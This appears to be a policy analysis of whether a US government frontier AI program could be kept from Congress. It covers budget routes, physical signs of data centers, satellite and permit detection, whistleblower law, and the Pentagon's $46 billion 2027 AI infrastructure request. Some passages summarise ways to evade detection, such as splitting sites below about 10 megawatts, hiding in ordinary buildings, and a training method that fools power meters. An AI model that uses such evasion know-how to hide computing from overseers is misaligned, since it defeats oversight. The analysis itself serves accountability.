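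The committees lose less, and how much they lose depends on the size of the bill. An agency that already has money for cloud computing may be able to use it to buy AI access without reprogramming, and perhaps without a new-start notice. Committee staff might see only a larger cloud bill. A rented run would be much harder to miss. The Pentagon's shared cloud contract averages less than $2 billion a year even at its ceiling, so a $2.6 billion run would cost more than the department could spend through it in an average year.

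Federal loans and purchase commitments involve congressional committees that have no role in classified budgets. The Defense Production Act, for example, generally requires thirty days' written notice to the House and Senate banking committees before aid for a single industrial shortfall exceeds $50 million, although the President can waive this requirement in a national emergency.

Using private suppliers also means that more people know about the work, including executives, lawyers, auditors and engineers. Suppliers sometimes fight the government in public, as Anthropic did. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* describes technology workers supporting Anthropic and urging Amazon and Microsoft to take the same position. But those workers were reacting to public contracts. A few dozen engineers with clearances are a weaker safeguard because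 they risk prison if they talk, and technicians in a rented data center may not know what their machines are computing.

Congress can ask the companies directly, but getting answers has become harder. An executive order of 20 November 2026 tells federal contractors to consult the White House before answering congressional inquiries and to withhold anything the White House considers privileged. Contractors that refuse could lose their contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January and have made government contracts a main target, so the order will probably end up in court. Until a judge rules, a committee that hears rumors of a secret AI contract can still question the agency and hold back its money, but it is less likely to get a frank answer from the supplier.

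## Signs outside the budget

A committee that gets no answer from an agency or its supplier can still look for physical evidence of an AI program. AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands outdoors or on the roof. A handful of manufacturers make the chips, and few people know how to train a frontier model with them. A budget label doesn't hide these signs, but they are much fainter for a small program than for a large one.

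### What each program would need

The table assumes that the government buys its own machines.

| | $1 billion program | $10 billion program | $50 billion program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips (H100-equivalents) | 15,000 | 150,000 | 770,000 |
| Cost of computing hardware | $0.4 billion | $4 billion | $20 billion |
| Hardware as a share of Nvidia's data center revenue in one quarter | 0.5% | 4.5% | 23% |
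| Power for the whole site | 18–21 megawatts | 180–210 megawatts | 920–1,080 megawatts |
| Site power compared with Colossus 2 | 2% | About a fifth | About the same |
| Land | 4 acres | 37 acres | 190 acres |
| Staff | 400 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

The power row multiplies the computers' draw by 1.2 to 1.4 to cover cooling and other losses, following Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The hardware row uses the same document's cost split for a gigawatt, $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for everything else. The land row is based on a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose owner announced a footprint of 100,000 square meters. The staff row is the roughest. Excluding the cost of running models, MiniMax and Z.ai spent 17% and 24% of their budgets on staff, so the table assumes a fifth, at $500,000 a person. For the largest program, a fifth would mean 20,000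 people, so the table assumes a $5 billion payroll instead.

Colossus 2, which xAI built in Memphis, was the largest AI data center operating in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts by Epoch AI's estimate. Amazon's New Carlisle site has since passed it. A $50 billion program in one place would therefore be one of the two or three largest AI sites in the world.

The local electricity company would be among the first to know about the data center. Memphis's utility published the locations of the substations serving xAI's first Colossus site and the 150-megawatt capacity of the main one. The $50 billion program would need six or seven substations of that size. But a utility that supplies a large, steady load doesn't necessarily know what it is for, since cryptocurrency mines run day and night, as AI data centers do. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a federal count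 of 137 such mines in the United States, some drawing up to 500 megawatts. The $10 billion program's power demand would fall well within that range.

A program could also generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that some aircraft carriers have reactors producing up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, and concludes that a government might generate substantial power covertly. One such plant could be enough for the $10 billion program, but the $50 billion program would need several.

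Only a few companies handle orders for advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the chips, and three firms make the fast memory they need. Nvidia reported $89 billion of data center revenue for the quarter to July 2026. An order worth 23% of that would be impossible to hide from Nvidia's managers, and other customers would notice delays in their own deliveries, but an order worth 0.5% would be routine. The $4 billion order is large, but one of the big cloud companies could add it to its own, much larger purchases.

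Land is the weakest sign, because even 190 acres is only about 6% of the 3,100 acres that the Air Force offered to data center developers in 2025. Construction is easier to spot because observers have many chances to photograph an unfinished building. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation.

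Researchers could also reveal a secret program, because they publish papers, speak at conferences and have colleagues who know where they work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, guessed that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. If a few hundred well-known AI researchers left their companies within a year and stopped publishing, their former colleagues would ask questions. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that intelligence agencies could also look for unusual hiring and chip rentals in financial records. A program that hired an AI company would avoid most of the departures, because the researchers would keep their jobs.

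### How outsiders find and measure a data center

Epoch AI keeps the most detailed public database of large AI data centers. Its staff find most sites through news, company announcements, other databases and social media posts. If they know only the county, they search satellite images of the area. In Madison County, Mississippi, for example, they spotted freshly cleared land and identified the buildings on it as Amazon's by matching them to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

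Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Epoch AI estimates the size of the site from the cooling units:

*Computer power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide, and used its model to estimate their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, or 212 megawatts by the standard conversion. Seven such towers on one building would be about enough to cool the whole $10 billion program.

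Permits are the other main source. Diesel backup generators pollute the air, so data centers normally need an air quality permit, and local governments often put the applications online with the number of generators, the address and the owner. A data center on a military base might not need a county building permit, but federal sites generally have to follow state air rules. The President can exempt many pollution sources at a federal site for a year at a time, but must report the exemptions to Congress every January. An exemption can also reveal a site. Since 1995 presidents have signed a yearly waiver from waste laws for the Air Force's "operating location near Groom Lake, Nevada", better known as Area 51.

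Product specifications suggest that the cooling model behind Epoch AI's power estimates could be wrong by a factor of two. But the two estimates that Epoch AI could check against a known cooling capacity were nearly perfect, and others fell between 77% and 118% of a reference value. Epoch AI had tuned the model on some of that data, so these results overstate its accuracy. Based on further analysis, Epoch AI says that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It would therefore usually estimate a 200-megawatt site at between 140 and 280 megawatts, which is accurate enough to distinguish the $10 billion program from either of the others.

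Misidentifying the cooling equipment is a more serious error. When Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious outdoor fans, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips, perhaps enough for the $1 billion program.

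Epoch AI estimates that its data center database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity on 6 November 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. In July, Koopmanschap and Barten had cited 15%. More than half of the world's AI computing may therefore be in buildings missing from the best public list. Many are abroad or too small to be a priority, and Epoch AI names sites below 100 megawatts as a particular gap. Epoch AI is more confident about the largest sites. It believes its data captures most record-holding sites from 2024 through 2028, according to *Largest AI Data Center*. A single site for the $50 billion program would come close to the record.

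The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested how well images can verify builders' claims. On 21 April 2025 the company behind the Ajman site announced that its steel structures were complete, but an image taken eighteen days earlier showed that parts of the foundations were still missing. In Memphis, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. Residents complained, and xAI began removing the extra ones. The author judges satellite images good for following construction but poorly suited to finding a data center from scratch, so a program would be harder to find if outsiders had no reason to look at a particular place.

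### Research on hidden projects

Most work on detection asks whether a government could cheat on a hypothetical treaty limiting AI development. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, estimate that physical detection starts to fail below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts. Above that, a data center needs large cooling plants that look odd on a small building. A 10-megawatt site fits into roughly 2,000 square meters, and only about 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket.

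Their evidence comes mainly from software that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. They note that this is a single study using public data and that intelligence agencies may do better. The sites in the sample were also not concealed. They conclude that they can't rule out a government hiding a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, but that hiding one of 100,000 would be difficult.

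The $1 billion program falls near the bottom of that uncertain range. Splitting its computers between two buildings could bring it below 10 megawatts a site. The $10 billion program would need about sixteen such buildings and the $50 billion program almost eighty. Training one model across scattered sites is harder than at a single site, and each extra building adds technicians, a power contract and perhaps a landlord.

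In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues (2025) also think that sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that the parties to a treaty could locate large data centers within days or weeks. They are less confident that anyone could prove that nobody is running a secret project on undeclared chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten give a rough upper limit on the size of such a project. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Much of the rest can probably be traced too, which leaves about a million chips unaccounted for. The $50 billion program would need three-quarters of those.

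The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a more precise estimate, which a reader quotes in the comments on the group's post *Additional research for Plan A*. The estimate is for a case in which China began diverting chips a year before a treaty took effect and both governments acted competently. The group's 80% interval for what China could acquire without the United States getting unambiguous evidence is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, or about 20,000 to 280,000 of 20.2 million chips. The $1 billion program falls just below this range, the $10 billion program is inside it, and the $50 billion program is nearly three times the upper end. The interval is a judgment about a hypothetical treaty, and according to the post, the group's members had different intuitions about covert projects. American officials might also have strong suspicions long before they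 had unambiguous evidence.

### What carries over to Congress

A hidden data center in Nevada gives off as much heat as one of the same size in Inner Mongolia, but it is easier to find because anyone can read local permits, utility records and newspapers. The 10-megawatt detection threshold is probably too high for undisguised sites in the United States.

The chip arithmetic applies poorly to an American agency, which can buy chips legally or through a contractor, while a country cheating on a treaty has to get them without the other side noticing. The agency's 150,000 chips could be among the 15.7 million whose owners Epoch AI already knows, and nobody would count them as missing. The AI Futures Project's range is therefore a better guide to how much computing could go missing altogether than to how much an agency could use in secret.

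Congress also can't count on intelligence agencies, which treaty inspectors would rely on for the best images, intercepted messages and human sources. Those agencies work for the executive branch, and one of them might be running the program. A legislator could buy commercial images instead, at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest questioning data center suppliers and inspecting suspect sites, both of which countries would have to negotiate in a treaty. But a congressional committee can subpoena a cooling company's records without anyone's agreement, and it can withhold an agency's funding until its members have seen a building.

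Secrecy would hide a $50 billion-a-year program mainly from Americans. Foreign governments might well notice it before most of Congress does, since they have their own satellites and more reason to look. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes how a rival government could also recruit agents at every level of the project and study the site's power use and electromagnetic emissions.

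### A secret program in an ordinary building

A secret program could use an ordinary data center without drawing much attention, even in plain view, because hundreds are under construction and most are built from the same chillers, generators and substations. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) found that a government could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea only under demanding conditions, mostly because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs. It found that hiding computers in ordinary industrial buildings would be much easier, since deliveries and staff going in and out look unremarkable.

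An agency could go further and rent part of a cloud company's site. The building would be public knowledge, but people would attribute it to the company's other customers. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not show who uses it or how much each customer uses. The $1 billion program would take up less than 2% of New Carlisle, and the $10 billion program about a sixth.

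This is a strong argument against relying on satellites at those two sizes, but a much weaker one at $50 billion. A program that large would fill a record-breaking site, and investors, rivals and Epoch AI all try to work out who uses the biggest sites. An AI company would also have to explain why it had built so much computing capacity and had so little to sell.

Measurements at the site could narrow down what the machines are doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a power meter, attached outside the chips, that can detect the regular rhythm of training when the operator claims to be only running finished models. The best evasion method the researchers found went undetected after a day in about one run in seven, and it needed 93% more computing to produce an equally good model. That method would roughly halve the size of the $10 billion program's largest run.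 But someone would have to install the meter. An agency that keeps a program from Congress would be unlikely to let committee staff do it, and a cloud company would need a reason to let them in.

### People who talk

A few people inside the program would know what the machines are for. The $1 billion program might employ 400 people and the $10 billion program 4,000, not counting builders, suppliers and the company lawyers who read the contracts. Most of them could reveal that the program exists. Far fewer would know that Congress had not been told, because an engineer with a badge and steady funding has good reason to assume that the committees approved it. The most likely whistleblowers are therefore budget officers, lawyers and managers who see what goes into the classified budget books.

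Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, employees and contractors of intelligence agencies can report an "urgent concern" to Congress through their inspector general. The term covers serious violations of law in the funding of an intelligence activity and willfully withholding important facts about that funding from Congress. The inspector general has fourteen days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the agency head then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects it, the employee may go to the committees directly after telling the agency head and following instructions on how to protect the secrets involved. Other laws protect service members and most employees of defense contractors who report wrongdoing to an inspector general or to Congress.

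The procedure's weak point showed in 2019, when an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's telephone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence held it back. The House Intelligence Committee learned of the complaint because the inspector general wrote to it, and received the text about six weeks after the officer filed it. That inspector general was independent enough to write the letter, but in January 2025 Trump dismissed the inspectors general of the Defense and Energy Departments, among others, and those two offices would receive complaints about most of the programs described here.

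Federal law forbids agencies from dismissing lawful whistleblowers or revoking their clearances in retaliation. But intelligence employees generally can't sue and have to appeal inside the executive branch, and they can't do their jobs without a clearance.

Complaints can also be wrong. In 2023 David Grusch, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told a House subcommittee under oath that the government had for decades hidden a program to recover and study crashed craft of non-human origin. A Pentagon review published in 2024 found no evidence for the program and attributed such claims largely to people misunderstanding real classified projects. A committee that received a similar warning about AI would have to check it, and its staff could start with the power bills and chip orders.

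People who go to a newspaper have no such protection. Giving classified defense information to a reporter can bring up to ten years in prison per count under the Espionage Act, which has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. Leaks still produced the 2013 figures for the spy agencies' budgets and the first public account of the warrantless wiretapping program. Newspapers had held the wiretapping story for about a year at the government's request, so even a successful leak may take a long time to reach the public.

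## A worked case: the Pentagon's open request for $46 billion of AI infrastructure

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $46.0 billion to build its own AI computing infrastructure. It published the request under the title "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure", as part of the $350 billion that the administration wanted to pass through reconciliation for fiscal 2027. The amount is close to the largest test sum, so the checks used so far apply to it almost unchanged.

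### What the money would buy

The Department of War said it had been buying scattered groups of GPUs whenever a need arose, and called this inefficient and unsustainable. It wanted the government to own a shared system instead, with a central "backbone", regional computing centers in the United States and abroad, and containerized computers for use in the field. The regional centers would support a "strategic training core" and also serve the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces around the world. Some of the money would go to sites that contractors own and run.

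Press reports in the spring gave the price as $46 billion, nearly $30 billion or $4.2 billion. The smaller figures are parts of the largest, as the line-item table at the end of the department's overview shows:

| Budget line | Kind of money | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| "Major Equipment", Office of the Secretary (the AI Arsenal) | Procurement | 29.5 |
| "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure", Defense Information Systems Agency | Procurement | 4.2 |
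| Defense Information Systems Agency, running costs | Operation and maintenance | 12.3 |
| Total | | 46.0 |

The $4.2 billion line for the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, had no money in 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, using the same budget documents, reported in *Пентагон запрашивает средства на создание единой ИИ-инфраструктуры* that this line covers modular data centers, cabling and encryption devices, and that the $12.3 billion is for building and upgrading data centers, including their power, cooling and secure rooms.

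The largest line, titled only "Major Equipment," received $0.5 billion in 2025 and $2.1 billion in 2026, and the 2027 request would raise it to $30.7 billion. The Department of War's *Defense-Wide Justification Book Volume 1 of 2* (2026) calls the project the AI Arsenal. The Pentagon would build hardened data centers at several sites, all certified for handling intelligence secrets, and fill them with a first fleet of GPUs and AI supercomputers. RIA Novosti puts the buildings in the $12.3 billion line, so perhaps both lines pay for buildings.

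At the commercial price of $38 billion per gigawatt, $29.5 billion buys about 780 megawatts of computers, or 780,000 H100-equivalents. That is almost the same size as the fleet in the $50 billion test program, though hardened buildings would lower the real number.

It is unclear whether the request is for a frontier AI program. It has no separate line for researchers or data, and the size of the "training core" is not public. A Pentagon official quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* said the machines would support AI across the federal government. The Pentagon was also rushing to use commercial models for battle management, threat analysis and supplies, so much of the computing would probably run models that companies had already trained.

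The money would also come only once. For 2028 to 2031, the "Major Equipment" line has planned regular funding of $135 million to $438 million a year, too little to replace the chips. If the training core did reach the frontier, it would fall behind within about a year.

### The classified item next to it

The same table lists $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence". The Department of War says only that the money will "accelerate disruptive capabilities" and that the details are classified. This item and $0.5 billion for AI demonstration projects bring the AI part of the request to $48.9 billion.

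The $2.4 billion is in an openly named research line, "Multi-Domain Joint Operations", so it is not in the labelled classified rows or the code-named ones. It is more than twice the smallest test sum.

The Pentagon published only the amount and the words "artificial intelligence" for one secret AI effort in this budget. The public can tell that the project exists, but not whether the money would go toward training a model, buying an existing one or something else, such as autonomous weapons.

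### The same sum inside the classified lines

The $46.0 billion equals 78% of the money requested for classified research in 2027, but none of the AI request is for research. Procurement is a closer comparison, because it makes up $33.7 billion of the request, more than the roughly $31 billion in the classified procurement rows.

| Budget total | $ billion | Whole request ($46.0 billion) | Procurement part ($33.7 billion) |
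|---|---|---|---|
| Classified research, 2026 total | 37.2 | 124% | 91% |
| Classified research, 2027 request | 58.7 | 78% | 57% |
| Classified purchases, 2027 request | 31.4 | 146% | 107% |
| Classified acquisition, 2027 request | 90.1 | 51% | 37% |
| Both intelligence programs, 2027 request | 131.9 | 35% | 26% |

The equipment alone would cost more than all the classified equipment in the 2027 request. The full $46 billion is more than twice the proposed $22 billion increase in classified acquisition, and nearly all of that increase is for research.

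Both procurement lines belong to defense-wide organizations, so the natural place to hide them would have been the defense agencies' classified purchases row. The AI equipment would have raised that row from $3.6 billion to $37.3 billion. Outsiders would not have known why, but anyone comparing two years of exhibits would have seen the tenfold increase, and the RIA Novosti report shows that Russian state media read these exhibits.

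Transfer rules would have blocked the Pentagon from taking the $46 billion out of existing funds, because the sum is six times the combined yearly transfer ceilings of the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence. The AI Arsenal is also a new start, so the Pentagon would have had to notify the defense committees.

The AI Arsenal would pay for its data centers from a procurement account rather than the military construction budget. Reconciliation rules allow this more readily than an ordinary defense act, in which the project might have needed a second secret entry for construction. Still, the Congressional Research Service notes that some members of Congress questioned whether the Pentagon's plans for the 2025 money matched the law.

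The committees would have learned of the program from the classified budget books, and they were already interested in data centers. *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reported that in June the House Appropriations Committee added language to its defense bill requiring scrutiny of data centers proposed for military installations. The staff who handled that language would very likely have noticed a secret request for several more.

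Appropriators also look at how secret agencies choose their suppliers. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reports the Senate committee's complaint that the Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office rely on contracts awarded without competition. The committee singled out two satellite projects that went to SpaceX, worth $4.2 billion and $2.3 billion. A secret AI program that hired a single AI company would invite the same complaint, over a contract many times larger.

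The physical signs would be nearly the same as those of the $50 billion test program, but fainter in any one place because the Pentagon planned to spread the computers over several sites. If there were, for illustration, ten sites, each would draw about 100 megawatts, still ten times the level below which physical detection starts to fail. Observers would probably find most of the buildings but not be able to tell what ran inside them.

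A classified request for the same sum would therefore have hidden the purpose from the public, but not the fact that something very large was being funded. The committees would have known about as much as they do now. The Pentagon would also have lost the advantage of the open request, because reconciliation money adds to the regular budget and no existing program has to shrink.

### What Congress did

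The $46 billion depended entirely on a reconciliation law, and the lawmakers who write the regular defense bills disliked that plan from the start. By June, Senate appropriators were calling the reliance on it "a terrible risk" (Novelly 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*). The House Appropriations Committee called the funding strategy "risky and uncoordinated" in its report on the 2027 bill, according to MeriTalk. It argued that purchases the Pentagon makes every year belong in the yearly bill. The committee approved its bill by 34 votes to 27.

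Congress passed none of the regular 2027 spending bills before the fiscal year began. The government has been running on a stopgap law signed on 2 September, which lasts until 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026).

On 16 November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft of its own bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026). The committee had yet to debate the draft, and its chair, Susan Collins, had not said when it would. The draft moves nearly $69 billion that the administration had sought through reconciliation into the regular budget.

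Little or none of that seems to be for AI computing. The summary in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists the main items: $40.6 billion for multiyear munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for Golden Dome, $5.7 billion for the F-35 fighter, and $5 billion for drones and defenses against them. If all of that is part of the $69 billion, about $8 billion remains for everything else. Even if all the rest went to AI computing, it would cover less than a fifth of the request. MeriTalk, which covers federal technology, compared the bill with the $46 billion request and reported no money for AI computing. The classified annex could contain some, but outsiders can't check.

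The Senate Appropriations Committee explained its reasons in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. It said that industry invests when it can expect steady orders, which one-time money doesn't provide. The committee called the administration's plan to start multiyear munitions contracts with one-time money "at best, a contradiction in terms". It also noted that a stopgap law does not extend programs funded through reconciliation, and that the Pentagon had committed only half of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after the reconciliation law passed.

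The objection is to the type of funding rather than to AI, and it applies well to the AI Arsenal because the chips would need regular replacement.

The Senate bill also indicates how hard it would be to fit $46 billion into the regular budget. The committee added $92 billion for its priorities but kept the total almost unchanged, so it had to cut about $92 billion elsewhere. Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request* reports cuts to shipbuilding and research. Adding the AI request would have increased the total cuts by half.

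In November Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). He said that if a bill was still possible, it would have to be much smaller and address the gap that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defense budget. Rogers supports higher defense spending, so his statement is more telling than an opponent's would be.

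Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate defense appropriations subcommittee, said that Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation, according to Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. He expected the final defense total to be closer to $1 trillion than to the Senate's $1.07 trillion. A party-line Republican bill could not pass once Democrats take over in January. The White House has asked that the next stopgap law include exceptions for munitions, a new battleship and Golden Dome, but Defense Daily's list of those exceptions doesn't include AI computing.

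By late November, no bill that looked likely to pass contained the $46 billion. Congress had not voted specifically on AI computing. The request was failing along with the rest of a package of largely unrelated items.

### Reading the open request both ways

The open request supports the view that the classified lines were too small or unsuitable. The administration asked for this much AI computing in public, although it had classified lines available and used a classified description for the $2.4 billion item in the same table. The equipment would not have fitted in those lines, and they would not have suited the types of funding or the construction involved.

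But other explanations are at least as good. The AI Arsenal would serve the whole government, so most of its users would have to know about it, as would any companies bidding on it. The administration has promoted AI heavily and had good reason to publicize the sum. Money from reconciliation would also not come out of other programs' budgets, whereas money from classified lines would. Any one of these would explain an open request even if the classified lines had been twice as large.

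We can infer almost nothing from the open request about how the government would fund smaller sums. An administration that asks openly for $46 billion may still put $1 billion in a classified budget line. Openly funded infrastructure could also make a secret program cheaper. If the government already owned 780,000 chips in buildings certified for secrets, an agency could train a model on them and pay only for staff and electricity. The committees would know about the chips but might not know about the model.

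A refusal might also push officials toward less visible routes. The largest source would be the 2025 reconciliation law. If half of its $156.2 billion for defense was still uncommitted in mid-2026, that left about $78 billion, more than the whole AI request. But the Pentagon would need a provision in that law broad enough to cover AI, and the committees, which already have its spending plans, would have reason to ask about a large change. The Pentagon's bookkeeping is weak, since it failed its ninth audit in November, according to Newsroom America. But an audit tests whether records are accurate and isn't designed to find programs that Congress never approved.

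Emergency money is another route. In June the White House asked for a supplemental appropriation of $87.6 billion, of which $67.1 billion was for defense. *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) found no dedicated money for AI software in the request. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no detail on what it would buy. A label that vague could cover a program of several billion dollars, at least until the committees asked for a breakdown. Lackey's company, Onebrief, sells AI planning software to the military and would gain from the dedicated line he recommends, but the gap he identifies is documented.

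He also explains why renting computers, the most obvious alternative, has become harder. Military commands pay for software mostly from operation and maintenance accounts, which also fund training and repairs. The war with Iran, which began on 28 February, had cost $29 billion by May, according to an incomplete Pentagon count. The Navy was already cutting flight hours and exercises. Cloud bills for a secret AI program would come out of the same strained accounts, and commanders who lost flight hours because of the program would have reason to complain.

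Congress can also add secret money to an open line on its own. The Senate draft would add $3.7 billion to the Space Force's public line for rocket launches, and Defense Daily reports that $2.1 billion of this is a "classified adjustment", twice the smallest test sum. The line would still be called "National Security Space Launch", and its published total would grow for a reason the public can't see. But the committee proposed the addition, so the money would be secret from the public and fully known to the appropriators.

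Private computing and federal loans also remain available, within the limits described earlier. None of these routes has publicly replaced the $46 billion request, and every one large enough to do so depends on committees that have just declined to fund it.

### The office with the new name

The Pentagon's main AI office became less open while the request was failing. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which awarded the four $200 million contracts in 2025, is now the Super Intelligence Office. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said existing programs and partnerships would continue without interruption.

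The office also redesigned its website and moved it from AI.mil to SI.mil. The leadership page used to list more officials but now names only Stanley and his deputy, Andy Mapes, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI software for command and targeting information, or describe other senior positions. An anonymous source told Vincent that the director named in August had left the post and several other senior jobs were empty.

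Vacancies could explain the short list of names without any intent to hide them. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI company, told Vincent that reorganizing is normal but that the identity of Maven's director is "not a minor detail", since contractors, Congress and troops need to know who is accountable. Outsiders can't infer anything about secret spending from the missing names. The $46 billion request went to the Secretary's office and the Defense Information Systems Agency, so the AI office's website would be the wrong place to look for it anyway. But outsiders have lost a list of people to call when a budget entry makes no sense.
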